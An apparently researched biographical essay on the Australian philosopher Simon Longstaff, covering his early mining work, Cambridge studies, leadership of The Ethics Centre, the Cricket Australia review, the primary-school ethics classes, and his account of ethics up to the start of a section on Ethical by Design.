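# Simon Longstaff: his career, The Ethics Centre and his views on technology and AI

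## Early work, Cambridge, academic posts and honours

Simon Longstaff (born 1958) is an Australian philosopher and the Executive Director of The Ethics Centre, a Sydney non-profit that helps people and institutions work through ethical questions. He has led it since 1991, when it was called the St James Ethics Centre. He works in applied ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with practical decisions in areas such as business, medicine and government.

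Readers interested in AI are most likely to know Longstaff from *Ethical by Design*, a set of principles for technology that he and Matthew Beard published in 2018 and that Aubrey Blanche adapted for AI in 2026. In 2026 he discussed AI at length with Georgie Healy on a Day One podcast, where he said that much of his work on it is with the medical profession, including talks to orthopaedic surgeons. (The published transcript swaps the two speakers' names, so nearly all of Longstaff's answers appear under Healy's name.) His working life began with cleaning toilets at a mine, and he came to AI as a generalist. None of his biographies mentions any training in computing.

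Most published accounts of Longstaff's life repeat text from The Ethics Centre or rely on what he recalled in interviews. They agree on the outline but differ in the dates and titles they give and in what they leave out.

### Groote Eylandt

Longstaff left school at 16, having completed his secondary education at Knox Grammar School in Sydney, according to the Hong Kong Housing Authority's *Dr Simon Longstaff*, a biography from about 2000. He told the podcast of Life Itself, a group that interviews people about unusual careers, that he had skipped a year and was younger than everyone else in his class. In the school holidays he had worked on farms in outback Queensland, where he learnt to fence, plough and press wool bales. He hoped to go to university one day but had no savings, so he took the job he could get.

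The job was on Groote Eylandt, a remote island off the Northern Territory in the Gulf of Carpentaria and the home of the Anindilyakwa people. The Groote Eylandt Mining Company (GEMCO), then owned by BHP and since taken over by South32, mined manganese there. Longstaff said in *What Simon Longstaff learnt about life from dolphin spotting*, an early-2020s interview in Money magazine, that he started three days after his seventeenth birthday. He was born on 23 December 1958, so he would have started at the very end of 1975. This is consistent with *Welcome to Country comes from a place of deep, sincere respect* (Longstaff, 2026), in which he wrote that he arrived a few days after the birthday and was working on the island early in 1976.

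He worked as a "service attendant", cleaning toilets, emptying bins, moving furniture and spraying chemical fog to control mosquitoes. GEMCO later moved him to its safety department, where he trained in ambulance work, firefighting and health and safety. He took his driving test in a fire engine. The island did not always have a doctor, and he has described trying to save a man who died in his care. He told Life Itself that no employer today would let someone his age at the time do such work.

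Older biographies leave out Longstaff's work cleaning toilets. The Hong Kong text and Policy Forum's *Simon Longstaff* mention only the GEMCO safety department, while his interviews and recent essays include the cleaning. The two accounts fit together as earlier and later stages of the same employment, though the older ones alone suggest a more conventional start.

Longstaff says those years did a good deal to shape how he works. He told Healy that some of his best conversations about large questions took place on the island with truck drivers, fitters and turners, and miners, most of whom had less schooling than he did. When people ask how to get a job like his, he tells them to go and work in an abattoir or a mine, though they expect him to recommend a Cambridge doctorate.

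The Lalara clan, one of fourteen Anindilyakwa clans, adopted him into its kinship system, and he received an Indigenous name, a totem and a songline (a route across land and sea that people remember through song). He still visits fifty years later. In his 2026 essay, he draws on what he saw in the 1970s to defend the "Welcome to Country", the greeting that Indigenous Australians give at the opening of many public events, against critics who regard it as a recent invention. On trips to Yenbakwa, a settlement on the land of the Amagula clan, visitors waited at the clan boundary, at an agreed time and place, until a party of Amagula men welcomed them and escorted them in. At night, anyone approaching another family's fire stopped at the edge of the light and waited to be recognised. This is good first-hand evidence for one island, and Longstaff is careful not to claim more, but it doesn't establish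 how far the modern ceremony follows older practice in other parts of Australia.

### The lesson on the wharf

The story he tells most often about the island is about dolphins. *The ethics of exploration* (2023), an extract from his contribution to a book on the future of exploration, gives the fullest written version. Some time after he turned seventeen, Anindilyakwa friends took him to the end of the wharf at Alyangula, where ships loaded the manganese ore, and asked whether he could see the dolphins. He looked hard and saw waves and a few fish. They laughed and told him his mistake was looking for dolphins. When he protested that they had just told him to, they answered that nobody sees dolphins that way: "What you see is the pattern made by a dolphin in the sea."

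Longstaff says he had grown up seeing the world as separate objects related to one another, such as a book on a table or a ship at sea. His friends were teaching him to take in the whole scene first. The pattern of the sea changes when dolphins are present, and a person who knows both patterns will notice the change before making out any animal. In the Life Itself interview, he says the same of a kangaroo in the bush. The story stays much the same each time he tells it. The Day One show notes credit the lesson to a single elder, but in his own versions a group taught him.

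Longstaff makes two different claims about how the wharf affected his philosophy, one of which is about method. He has worked with soldiers preparing for war, on end-of-life decisions in hospitals, and in banking, sport and government. He says he keeps recognising in one field a pattern he has met in another, and can apply what he learnt in the earlier one. His reading of recent Australian scandals looks like an example, although he does not link it to the wharf himself. At about the same time, churches had mishandled sexual abuse by clergy, banks had charged fees to dead customers and politicians had misused public money. He saw these as a single failure by institutions that had stopped asking what they were for.

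In the exploration essay he also argues that a person might view the world through any of "nine or so" ethical lenses. Each of us has a dominant one and can miss things that are plain to someone with another, much as he missed the dolphins. He says Western explorers assumed that their own individualistic outlook was the standard for judgment, and so overlooked the rights and knowledge of the Indigenous peoples they met.

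The first claim calls for some caution because Longstaff did not draw the connection until decades later. He told Healy that it came to him during a radio interview with the broadcaster Richard Fidler, when he heard himself say that his work was all about patterns and suddenly remembered where he had learnt to see them. He told Money magazine that he had realised it only "a short while ago", which would be more than forty years after the event. So the story is strong evidence of how he now understands his work, but weaker evidence of how he came to work that way. Reasoning from one case to a similar one is also an old method in ethics, called casuistry, and a philosopher could learn it from books. None of this makes the lesson less real, but it may not have been his only source for the method.

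### Law, Tasmania and Cambridge

After Groote Eylandt, Longstaff studied law in Sydney and gave it up. The biographies do not name the university or the years. He told Life Itself that he had expected law to be about justice, but found that much of it was applying rules and precedents, which sometimes produce an unjust result or keep an unjust law going. He admits that this is "probably a bit unfair" and says he has since seen Australia's highest court, the High Court, deliver substantive justice. But legal practice would not have left him room for the questions he cared about, such as what makes a good life or a good society.

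He moved to Tasmania, took a bachelor's degree in education and taught for a while. The degree was presumably from the University of Tasmania, since the notice for an event there, *Dr Simon Longstaff AO in conversation with Professor Rufus Black* (2019), describes him as an alumnus. The Ethics Centre's current biography mentions his law studies and teaching but not the education degree. That degree is given in the Hong Kong Housing Authority text, which omits the law studies.

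Magdalene College, Cambridge (2013) lists him in its magazine for former members as "Dr S A Longstaff (1986)", and the year in brackets is evidently when he joined. This fits the Wheeler Centre's *Simon Longstaff*, which describes five years of study and work at Magdalene before he returned to Australia in mid-1991. He held scholarships and studied for a Master of Philosophy (MPhil) and then a Doctor of Philosophy (PhD). His research dealt with connected questions in political philosophy, ethics and the philosophy of education. Before he left, he also lectured at the university and consulted for the Cambridge Commonwealth and Overseas Trusts, which fund students from abroad.

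None of the biographies gives the title of Longstaff's doctoral thesis or the year of the degree, and web searches do not turn them up either. The Cambridge library catalogue would be the place to look. The biographies also do not describe what he argued in the thesis, so readers cannot use them to trace his later ideas back to it.

Longstaff told Life Itself that he had always been the small boy in the class, and that once he had his doctorate he felt he had nothing left to prove. This changed how he read Plato's dialogues. He had enjoyed Socrates as the clever man who wins the argument, but now saw him as someone who was trying to understand and who meant it when he said he knew nothing.

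Socrates was also his model for leaving the university. Longstaff liked that Socrates did philosophy with whoever turned up in the agora, the public square of Athens. One of the first things he did on returning to Australia was set out a circle of seats in a busy public place in Sydney, with a cardboard sign inviting people to sit down and talk to a philosopher. He does not dismiss academic philosophy, and describes himself as something like an interpreter who puts complicated ideas into a form that people outside the universities can use.

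### Posts, fellowships and the Order of Australia

His main post since then has been at The Ethics Centre. Almost every source dates it from 1991. Money magazine gives 1980, which must be a mistake because the organisation did not exist until 1989. The Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's *Dr Simon Longstaff* calls him Chief Executive, but his usual title is Executive Director.

He also held many part-time roles. He was the first president of the Australian Association for Professional and Applied Ethics. By about 2000 he also sat on the global conduct committee of BHP (the parent company of his first employer), chaired a code of conduct committee at the insurer MLC Life, served on an ethics committee for the New South Wales prison service and wrote a column for *The Australian*. Later biographies also list him as deputy chair of the Global Reporting Initiative, which writes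 standards for companies' reports on their social and environmental effects.

His university titles since Cambridge have been honorary or adjunct professorships. An honorary or adjunct professor in Australia usually has a main job elsewhere. The university gives the title in recognition of the person's expertise, or in return for some teaching or advice, and the holder does not join the regular salaried staff.

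The Australian Graduate School of Management (AGSM), part of the business school at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), brought in outside leaders as adjuncts to provide Indigenous expertise across its programs, according to UNSW's *AGSM appoints four Indigenous Adjunct leaders* (2019).

In June 2016 the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra made Longstaff an honorary professor at its National Centre for Indigenous Studies, according to the podcast Real Democracy Now!. He is also an adjunct professor at AGSM, though his biographies give no starting date. They rarely mention both posts. The speakers' agency Claxton Speakers uses nearly the same text as The Ethics Centre's current biography, but lists the ANU post instead of the AGSM one. The most likely explanation is that the AGSM title is newer and replaced the other in the standard text. It is unclear whether the ANU appointment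 has ended.

He is a fellow of the accounting body CPA Australia, the Australian Risk Policy Institute and the Royal Society of NSW, which lists him as a fellow from 2017. Some older biographies also call him a fellow of the World Economic Forum, but the Real Democracy Now! episode describes him as a former fellow.

Longstaff's highest honour is his appointment as an Officer of the Order of Australia (AO) in 2013. Officer was then the second of the order's four ranks, below Companion (AC) and above Member (AM) and the Medal (OAM), according to the Governor-General of Australia's *Australia Day 2013 Honours* (2013). Ducere Wales' *Dr Simon Longstaff AO* has the right letters but calls him a "Member", which is one rank too low. He received the honour for "distinguished service to the community" in promoting ethical standards in business and governance, for improving corporate responsibility,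 and for his service to philosophy. The Royal Society of NSW describes his achievements in the same words, so its fellowship is hardly a separate assessment of his philosophical work.

Evidence of Longstaff's standing outside the universities is mostly testimony from people who know him. The businesswoman Carol Schwartz said she did not know a single chief executive or chairman in corporate Australia who had not worked with him, and his biographies have repeated the remark since. The Labor politician Luke Gosling quoted it in a parliamentary tribute, in which he called Longstaff "an applied philosopher" and a mentor. Gosling had graduated in 2010 from the Vincent Fairfax Fellowship, an ethics leadership program, and said it had shown him the Centre's work first-hand.

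## Leading The Ethics Centre since 1991

The Centre was less than two years old when Longstaff took charge. The Anglican parish of St James' Church in King Street, Sydney, set it up in November 1989 with a group of business and professional leaders, in response to the corporate excesses of the 1980s. According to The Ethics Centre's *Annual Review 2018–19*, its first office was a room in the church crypt, and fewer than five organisations were willing to fund it. It then worked from empty office space that supporters lent it, and took 25 years to find a permanent home.

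Longstaff recalls that the Centre was at first "more form than substance", a good idea that nobody had yet carried out, and his job was to carry it out. The founders wanted to help business make more humane decisions, and Ducere Wales describes part of his role as getting managers, and the people who advise and regulate them, to include ethics in their strategic thinking. Peter Joseph, the Centre's chairman for many years, says the founders wanted it to be a catalyst for good decisions and "certainly not" a moral policeman. Published accounts do not identify who ran the Centre before 1991.

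The Centre has been independent of the church since 1996, according to the website of the parish, St James' King Street. It is now a secular charity for people of any religion or none. Press reports still used the saint's name for it in June 2014, but by the time of the 2018–19 review it had become The Ethics Centre.

Longstaff is still Executive Director, according to The Ethics Centre's staff page, and he was writing for its website in late November 2026. He has led the centre for about 35 of its 37 years.

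### Advice to companies, and the cricket review

Much of the Centre's work is consulting. In 2018–19 it worked on 24 advisory projects and trained about 4,500 people from 45 organisations. It helps clients write down their purpose, values and principles, and advises them on codes of conduct and conflicts of interest. It also runs the Ethics Alliance, a membership group that then had 40 employers with more than 150,000 staff in total. When members complained that late payment was crippling small suppliers, the Alliance produced a guide to fair purchasing.

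In *Can Australian cricket find one truth?*, Longstaff (2026) recalls that a major bank made him the final arbiter of disputes with its staff. In one case, the bank had accused an employee of falsely taking credit for a transaction. Both sides were sincere, and eighteen months of inquiries had gone against the employee. Longstaff sent the bank's representatives to the nearest branch for a fresh printout. The record ran to two pages, but the computer screen showed only the first. The second page contained everything the employee had claimed.

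The Centre's best-known commission came from Cricket Australia, the sport's national governing body. In March 2018, cameras in Cape Town caught an Australian player rubbing the ball with sandpaper, which is against the rules because it changes how the ball moves through the air. Cricket Australia punished three players and then asked the Centre to review its culture. Longstaff led the team, which used a Centre process called Everest to compare the organisation's professed values with how its people behaved and the systems that drove their behaviour. The team read policies and codes, and interviewed board members, players, administrators and sponsors. Their main finding was that Cricket Australia had pursued winning without regard for the consequences. Cricket Australia agreed to carry out 34 of the team's 41 recommendations and published a redacted version of the report.

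In May 2019 Cricket Australia announced that code of conduct charges had fallen by 74 per cent. The fall is encouraging, but the figure comes from the client, and a count of charges can't show whether the players had told the truth about 2018.

That question arose again in November 2026, when the retired player Usman Khawaja published a memoir alleging that the whole team had known about the sandpaper and that players had also used it in the previous match. Prokerala's *'I was left with a blank wall'* (2026) reported that the captain, Pat Cummins, called the allegations "complete and utter nonsense". Longstaff wrote that his terms of reference had explicitly ruled out investigating the events, but his team had picked up faint "whispers" that the public record was incomplete. He went back to some of his interviewees and offered them the chance to amend their statements, but nobody did. He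 wrote that if Khawaja is right, "then I was also lied to".

He also complained about what happened to his recommendations. The Australian Cricket Council, which was meant to bring the game's main groups together, seemed to him dormant or dead. Cricket Australia had appointed him its first Ethics Commissioner but referred only one issue to him before his term lapsed. So the count of 34 accepted recommendations doesn't show how many lasted. He now wanted the players to meet somewhere safe and compare their memories. Three days after that essay appeared, Cricket Australia set out its plans for a forum and ruled out any judgment on the 2018 players or the old sanctions, according to The Queenslander's *No witch hunt* (2026).

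### Ethi-call, the banking oath and the debates

Ethi-call is a free telephone line for people facing a hard decision. The Centre started it in the early 1990s, soon after Longstaff arrived, and pays for it entirely from donations. A trained volunteer counsellor helps callers separate facts from assumptions, work out which values and principles matter to them, and look for options they could live with. The counsellor does not tell them what to do. People call about the care of relatives, trouble at work and, often, whether to speak up.

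Simon Kennedy Jewell, an Ethi-call counsellor, was a 24-year-old aid worker in Yemen when a superior told him to refuse rations to a group of refugees. A riot followed and left him with post-traumatic stress disorder, and he later joined the helpline to help others facing similar dilemmas. The Centre calls Ethi-call the only service of its kind in the world. In 2018–19 it had only 17 volunteers, who gave about 250 hours of counselling to hundreds of callers. Longstaff said it was the service most worth expanding, but that the Centre lacked the money.

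The Banking and Finance Oath also binds people in the industry as individuals and places no duty on their employers. A biography on the website The Org credits Longstaff with helping to "give birth to" the oath, and he has sat on its board. The Centre still lists the oath and its related events and discussions among its activities. The oath depends on conscience and the opinion of colleagues, and there seem to be no published figures on whether those who take it behave differently.

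For the general public, the Centre stages the Australian version of Intelligence Squared (IQ2), a debate series that began in London. Two sides argue for and against a blunt proposition, and the audience votes. The four debates of 2018–19, on ageism, capitalism, fossil fuels and immigration, drew 3,532 people.

### Ethics classes in schools

Public primary schools in New South Wales set aside time for volunteers from religious groups to teach Special Religious Education, usually called Scripture. Parents can withdraw their children, and about a quarter of pupils did not attend. Those pupils had supervised private study instead of a lesson.

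In Primary Ethics' *Dr Simon Longstaff is our new Chair* (2025), Longstaff traces the ethics program to an email from Peter Carre, a parent at Neutral Bay Public School in Sydney, who asked whether the school could have ethics classes. Parents, the state federation of parents' associations and the Centre then lobbied for years. In 2009 supporters made a joint submission asking the education minister, Verity Firth, to approve a pilot. The government agreed, and the Centre ran the pilot in 2010 in consultation with the education department.

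Churches objected, including the Anglican Diocese of Sydney, to which the Centre's founding parish belonged. They mainly feared that ethics would take pupils away from Scripture. *Govt trial decimates SRE*, an article on the Sydney Anglicans' news site, pointed to a letter to parents that offered ethics to every child, including those already in Scripture. It also relayed complaints that teachers had recruited pupils for the trial and misinformed some of them about the course. In *Trial of ethics lessons* (2010), a submission on behalf of Archbishop Peter Jensen, the diocese noted that the official inviting its views had not set out the evaluation's terms of reference. After the result, Jude Hennessy, who directed Catholic Scripture teaching in the Wollongong diocese, told a Catholic newspaper that the terms were so narrow that the government must have had an outcome in mind, as Catholic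 News World (2010) reported.

The trial covered ten schools and about 500 pupils over ten weeks, using lessons by the philosopher Philip Cam. Sue Knight of the University of South Australia and three colleagues evaluated it in a 102-page report. The blog post *Ethics trial concludes* (2010) reproduces the minister's summary that pupils were highly engaged and that the course enabled them to discuss and understand the principles of ethical decision-making. The evaluators also saw evidence that ethics and Scripture could "exist respectfully side by side", according to a passage reproduced in Why Evolution Is True's *Secular ethics classes a success in Oz* (2010). They concluded that the state could use the trial as a model if it chose to set up classes.

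These findings support the claim that the classes were workable and that children liked them. They are much weaker evidence that the children reasoned better afterwards, which ten weeks could hardly have shown. Catholic critics also alleged that the evaluator had a conflict of interest, because Knight and Cam had both held office in the same federation of philosophy-in-schools associations. By the end of 2011 Primary Ethics, the body that now runs the classes, had hired Knight as lead author of its curriculum. None of this shows that the evaluation was wrong, but an evaluator without these connections would have been more persuasive.

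The government then asked for public comment. Of 750 submissions, 730 were in favour, though people who write to an inquiry are not a fair sample of parents. On 1 December 2010 parliament amended the Education Act to give pupils who do not attend Scripture a legal right to attend philosophical ethics classes. This right is narrower than the offer in the trial, and it partly met the churches' main objection.

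The Centre had founded Primary Ethics as a separate non-profit company on 4 November, four weeks before the law changed, and was its only member. Brooke and Russell (2012) explain in *Submission to NSW Parliamentary Inquiry into the Education Amendment (Ethics) Act 2010* that volunteers passed a police check, took an online course and two days of face-to-face training, and then taught a 30-to-45-minute class each week from a set script of stories, cases and questions. Pupils were to learn what is wrong with both blind appeals to authority and relativism, the view that no moral answer is better than another. Longstaff chaired the board committee that reviewed every lesson. Knight revised each lesson in response, and the education department checked that it suited the age group.

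A bill to repeal the classes led to a parliamentary inquiry, but the classes survived. At a hearing on 24 February 2012, one witness reminded the committee that Knight had already assessed the trial for the government, according to the transcript from NSW Parliament (2012). By then Primary Ethics had two paid staff and 470 trained volunteers teaching about 4,400 pupils in 166 schools, roughly 4 per cent of the children it estimated stayed out of Scripture. It aimed to reach 800 schools and 65,000 pupils a week by 2017, and still planned to develop ways of measuring the classes' effect on children's reasoning. Classes have since run in more than 500 schools, which is a lot for a volunteer body but well short of the plan.

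In February 2025 Longstaff became chair of Primary Ethics when its founding chair, Bruce Hogan, retired, and the organisation moved into the Centre's offices. By 15 December 2025 the chair was Roger Reidy, who said that Primary Ethics was in transition towards "a potential merger" with the Centre, according to Primary Ethics (2025). The announcement does not mention Longstaff's departure. He may have left because it was awkward to lead both parties to a merger, but that is a guess. A new chief operating officer was to report to the Primary Ethics board "for the foreseeable future", so the merger was evidently not imminent, and it is unclear whether it has since gone ahead.

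### The Festival of Dangerous Ideas and the 2014 dispute

The Centre and the Sydney Opera House founded the Festival of Dangerous Ideas in 2009, with Longstaff as a co-curator. At the first festival, the writer Christopher Hitchens argued that religion poisons everything, and Cardinal George Pell replied that without God we are nothing. The Opera House withdrew after eight years. The Centre moved the festival to Cockatoo Island in Sydney Harbour in 2018 and filled 14,636 seats over two days. The pandemic stopped the 2020 festival, but the event has since returned. Danielle Harvey now directs it.

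On 24 June 2014 the organisers announced a talk titled "Honour Killings Are Morally Justified" by Uthman Badar, a Sydney writer and spokesman for the Islamist group Hizb ut-Tahrir. They cancelled the talk within hours.

The talk suited the festival, which invited speakers to take an idea to its extreme. openDemocracy's *Dangerous silence debating honour killings* quotes Longstaff as saying that the festival's aim was "to push boundaries to the point where you become extremely uncomfortable". Badar's subject was less extreme than his title. He was to ask why Western countries so often act as the "moral judge" of such killings, according to Mamamia's *How on earth did this even happen in the first place?*. He said that he had agreed to the title but had not chosen it, and that it was "ludicrous" to suggest he would advocate honour killings "as understood in the west". That qualification unsettled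 a philosopher writing in The Conversation (*Dangerous ideas honour killings and moral seriousness*), who thought the title promised "a defence of something utterly indefensible".

Others were angrier. Pru Goward, the state's Minister for Women, called the talk "abhorrent", The New Daily reported in *Festival of Dangerous ideas cancels ‘dangerous’ talk* (2014). Women's Agenda's *There is no honour in killing any woman* reported that a second minister rebuked the organisers and that some people called for a boycott. A women's health service made the most serious objection, warning that the discussion might have put Australian lives in danger, Carisbrooke reported for the broadcaster SBS in *Sydney festival cancels 'honour killings' lecture*.

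The organisers gave two explanations for the cancellation. The Opera House said in a statement, reproduced by Crikey, that the title had given the wrong impression of what Badar meant to discuss. Longstaff said the reason was "simply the level of public outrage", which would have prevented Badar from even opening the question for discussion, according to IOL's *Australia cancels talk on honour killings*. Longstaff's explanation is more convincing, because a bad title can be changed and Badar had two months in which to speak under a better one.

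Badar blamed Islamophobia and "hysteria", and Longstaff came close to agreeing. In a tweet reprinted in *Sydney Opera House bans Islamist speech* (Lebrecht, 2014), he asked whether the "Islamophobes" had not "already won the day" if being a Muslim was enough to keep someone from raising a contentious subject. A talk with that title would have caused an uproar whoever gave it, though Islamophobia may well explain some of the hostility. Longstaff was also one of the people who had approved the program and then withdrawn the talk. His tweet did not address the women's health service's worry, which was about women's safety and not the speaker's religion.

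### Money and independence

The Centre started without an endowment and has never built up much capital. Joseph wrote in the 2018–19 review that its expenses had often exceeded its revenue and that it had survived more than its share of "near death" experiences. It got its premises in central Sydney through the donor John Boyd and a group of supporters that included the city council and the property companies GPT and Grocon.

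Its donors have also included BHP, Woolworths and two of Australia's largest banks, ANZ and Westpac. Longstaff has chaired a corporate responsibility panel at Woolworths and sat on a similar forum at BHP, whose subsidiary gave him his first job. He has also held advisory roles at AMP Capital and Nestlé. The Centre promotes an oath for bankers and made a submission to the royal commission on financial misconduct. An organisation this short of money has an obvious reason to go easy on its donors, and they may gain some respectability from the association. Carol Schwartz meant it as a compliment when she said that every chief executive she knew had worked with Longstaff, but her remark also suggests that he could judge few large companies as an outsider.

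Web searches turn up no published criticism of the Centre on these grounds. Critics in the press have instead criticised the festival and the school classes. The safeguards the Centre publishes are mostly statements of principle. It promises not to compromise its independence or to trade what is right for what is "easy – or profitable", even if this sets it against the powerful. It also names its major supporters. A rule on which donors to refuse, or on declaring when a client is also a donor, would be a firmer safeguard, but neither is easy to find.

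The cricket review is probably the best public test of how the Centre treats a paying client. Longstaff's team delivered a report that embarrassed Cricket Australia, and a Financial Times editorial praised it as a warning to business. Longstaff has continued to criticise Cricket Australia in public. But the client decided what the team could investigate, which parts of the report the public could read and which recommendations to keep up. Eight years later, people in Australian cricket were still arguing about the question that the terms of reference had excluded.

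## His account of ethics, from business dilemmas to technology design

Longstaff's account of ethics starts from a question that Plato attributes to Socrates: "What ought one to do?" He set it out most fully in *Ethics and the Mission of Anglican Education* (Longstaff, 2007), a lecture at Shore, an Anglican school in Sydney. There he treats "ethics" as a label for the long effort to answer that question, much as "aesthetics" is a label for inquiry into beauty. The question covers everyday acts as well as euthanasia and war. It is also practical, because people have to act before they have a complete theory. Because Socrates asked about "one" and not "I", an answer has to hold for anyone in relevantly similar circumstances.

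### Ethics and morality

Longstaff defines a morality as a ready-made package of values and principles that a person can adopt whole, such as Christianity, Judaism, Islam, utilitarianism or Kantianism. Someone who applies the package lives a moral life, but must also examine it to live an ethical one. He therefore thinks it "quite possible to be a highly moral person without being at all ethical".

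He drew the same distinction in his Day One interview with Healy, saying that people may be truthful or generous out of habit and, if asked why, can say only that their parents raised them that way. Longstaff told his audience at Shore that he would choose a world of habitual kindness over a cruel one, but that it would fall short of what human beings can be. He also worries about habit because, in his experience, basically good people do some of the worst damage in organisations by following custom without thinking and then explaining that everybody does it.

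Most philosophers don't distinguish the two words this way. Cicero coined the Latin word behind "moral" to translate the Greek word behind "ethical", and academics today mostly treat "ethics" and "moral philosophy" as names for one subject. Those who do separate the terms disagree about how. Hegel's distinction is nearly the reverse of Longstaff's. He used "morality" for the individual's own reflective judgement and "ethical life" for the shared custom of family, society and state.

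Longstaff knows that common usage differs from his own. In *The role of ethics in commercial and professional relationships*, Longstaff (1996) granted that a dictionary definition is "definitive" before arguing that dictionaries miss a subtle distinction. He is happy for people to speak loosely in conversation, and he has used the terms loosely himself. *Ethical by Design*, by Beard and Longstaff, uses "ethical responsibility" in one place and "moral responsibility" in another with the same meaning.

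So the vocabulary is Longstaff's own stipulation, and he could call the two things reflective and habitual morality without losing the contrast. But two difficulties remain whichever words he uses. The first is that examining your values doesn't guarantee good ones, since a person could think hard and settle on cunning. Longstaff answers in a note to the lecture that the choice has objective limits. He says people who treat violence, force or fraud as good "ultimately fail", because such values destroy the life of a community. This is shaky as a claim about history, since some violent empires lasted for centuries.

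The other difficulty is that habit does more good than he allows. Towards the end of *Ethical by Design*, he and Beard describe a young marine in Vietnam pointing his rifle at a woman's head. His officer said only, "Marines don't do that", and the marine lowered the rifle. They use the story to show that designers need character as well as rules. Yet the officer's remark closely resembles "That's just the way we do things around here", which Longstaff gave in 2007 as the typical excuse of someone who has stopped thinking. The marine's training saved the woman, and nobody would wish he had paused to examine it first.

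### Values, principles, purpose and the law

Longstaff divides Socrates' question into two smaller ones, about what is good and what is right. Values are what a person considers good, and they guide the choice between options. Someone who values trust will choose whatever builds it, unlike someone who values cunning. Principles limit the means a person may use to pursue those values. His examples are the golden rule, acting on a well-informed conscience, and the "sunlight test", which permits only actions you would let the people you most admire read about in the local paper.

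He calls these principles "thin" because none of them specifies what you should want. The golden rule, for instance, doesn't specify how you should wish others to treat you. People with very different values can therefore share a principle, but it is only as good as the values of the person applying it. For example, someone who admires swindlers could carry out a swindle and still pass the sunlight test.

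In the 2007 lecture, the framework has only values and principles. By 2018 the Centre had added purpose, the reason a person or organisation exists, which is supposed to explain the choice of values and principles. Purpose fits organisations more easily than individuals, because somebody founded the organisation for a reason. Beard and Longstaff remark that a law firm would look odd if it did not list justice among its values.

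Longstaff's account of ethics doesn't guarantee an answer in every case. In the 1996 chapter he imagines someone who believes in telling the truth and in not harming others, but finds that telling the truth will do harm. No calculation helps, and the person has to "muddle through", perhaps to the least bad option. He thinks the hardest choices are between one good and another, which no religion or moral code can settle. This view is honest, but it limits what he can expect from any list of principles, including his own.

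Longstaff treats law as a separate standard from ethics. Some laws rest on an ethical insight, as the law against murder rests on a right to life. Others are unjust, such as the laws of apartheid in South Africa, which are his example. Anyone who calls those laws unjust is judging them by a standard outside the law. In 1996 he went further and rejected legal positivism, the view that a rule counts as law because of facts such as who enacted it, whatever its merits. The apartheid example does not support that rejection, because a positivist can agree that a valid law is unjust. Longstaff also thinks law has less influence on how people behave than is commonly supposed. He told Healy that people in Sydney mostly don't rob one another, and that this isn't because there is a policeman on every corner.

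### Two books, thirty years of eggs and poker

Longstaff's 1997 book for managers, *Hard Cases, Tough Choices*, covers common problems at work: sexual harassment and discrimination, the limits of fair competition, balancing profit against the welfare of staff, and running a business in a foreign culture. According to the bookseller's description, success with such problems depends on knowing the process of ethical decision-making, so Longstaff evidently aimed to teach a way of deciding more than a set of answers. The book is out of print.

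In his December 1996 chapter, Longstaff replies to Albert Carr, who had argued in an influential article that business resembles poker. Poker players expect bluffing and do not call it lying, and Carr thought business people could treat bluffing the same way. Longstaff answers that everyone at a poker table has agreed to the rules, while business involves people who never had the chance to consent. This argument works well for customers, neighbours and most employees, but less well for two experienced negotiators who each expect the other to bluff, as Longstaff half concedes. He accepts that private practices might have rules of their own, but doubts that anyone should want to live by one set of values at work and another at home.

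The same reply applies to at least part of the problem of working abroad. A manager who pays bribes because everyone there does is making Carr's argument on a larger scale, and the people harmed by the corruption did not agree to play.

Twenty years later, Longstaff (2017) wrote *Everyday Ethics* for a general audience. It starts from small decisions, such as whether to tell a friend that you saw her boyfriend kissing someone else, or whether to promise your mother that you'll wear an ugly jumper. The book is meant to guide readers through choices that mostly go unnoticed but together shape a life.

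One of its examples is whether to buy eggs from free-range hens or cheaper ones from caged birds, and he used it again with Healy in 2026. He said a shopper who stops at the shelf and asks which to buy is already "doing ethics", but he did not say which to choose. Roughly, his scheme would treat feeding a household as the purpose, and thrift and the welfare of hens as values the shopper has to weigh. The golden rule doesn't settle whether "others" includes chickens. A shopper on a tight budget and a richer one might both reason well and choose different eggs.

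Healy replied that her household buys only free-range, because she had kept pet chickens as a child and her husband had not. Her answer illustrates the distinction between ethics and morality, and a problem with it. The purchase is ethical in Longstaff's sense because she has a reason drawn from experience. But she has presumably stopped asking the question each week, and he told her that a person living an ethical life is "always thinking about it". Taken literally, that standard would be impractical for everyday shopping. A more workable one would be to examine a habit once, and again if something changed.

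Independent reviews of either book are hard to find. The publisher's page for *Everyday Ethics* quotes praise from the writer Hugh Mackay, who called it a "perfect starting point", and from the company director Wendy McCarthy, who liked its clear writing and its "barbecue issues". Publishers choose such comments to sell books, so this praise is weak evidence that the arguments are sound.

### Ethical by Design

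Longstaff's work first dealt with technology as another area where people make choices. In 2007 the Centre was sponsoring a school trial of the Values Exchange, a system that presented pupils with dilemmas. These included whether to download copyrighted material for free and whether to tell two girls that they probably carried a gene predisposing them to breast cancer.

Longstaff treated the subject more fully in *Ethical by Design*, published in September 2018. He wrote it with Matthew Beard, a moral philosopher who had worked mainly on military ethics and had advised the Australian Army. The Ethics Centre's web page for the report, *Ethical By Design* (2018), quotes Beard as saying that many technology scandals happen because people aren't equipped to see the whole ethical picture. The Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook users' data, had become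 public only months earlier.

Beard and Longstaff worry more about routine design than about killer robots and nuclear power. The scientists who built the atomic bomb knew that they faced an ethical choice, whereas someone adjusting a news feed may not notice one. Beard and Longstaff argue that technology isn't neutral even before anyone uses it, because its design makes some actions easier and others harder. A cash machine, for example, requires a PIN. A use that a design makes possible is called an affordance. A park bench allows sleeping, unless the designer has added bars to keep homeless people off it. Designers therefore share responsibility with users, who may use a technology in ways that nobody planned.

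In the report, Beard and Longstaff start from the belief that human beings have a special worth and deserve respect "no matter the cost". They admit that some people regard this as prejudice or vanity, but they take it as given. They then look for a reflective equilibrium by comparing particular judgements with general theories and adjusting both until they fit. They survey six schools of thought, from consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, to existentialism, which stresses freedom and responsibility. They expect the result to appeal to every reasonable person.

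That is too hopeful, because reflective equilibrium can make one person's views consistent, but two people may each reach it and still disagree. The report also doesn't show any theory being adjusted. A strict consequentialist could not accept that good ends never justify bad means, or that respect for persons must hold whatever the consequences. Beard and Longstaff have something closer to a list of concerns that most traditions share, which is still a sensible basis for advice to designers.

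Beard and Longstaff's governing principle is "ought before can". Philosophers often say that "ought implies can", since nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Beard and Longstaff add that being able to build something is no reason to build it. They then set out seven more principles, most with a case study.

| Principle | What it asks of designers | Case or illustration |
|---|---|---|
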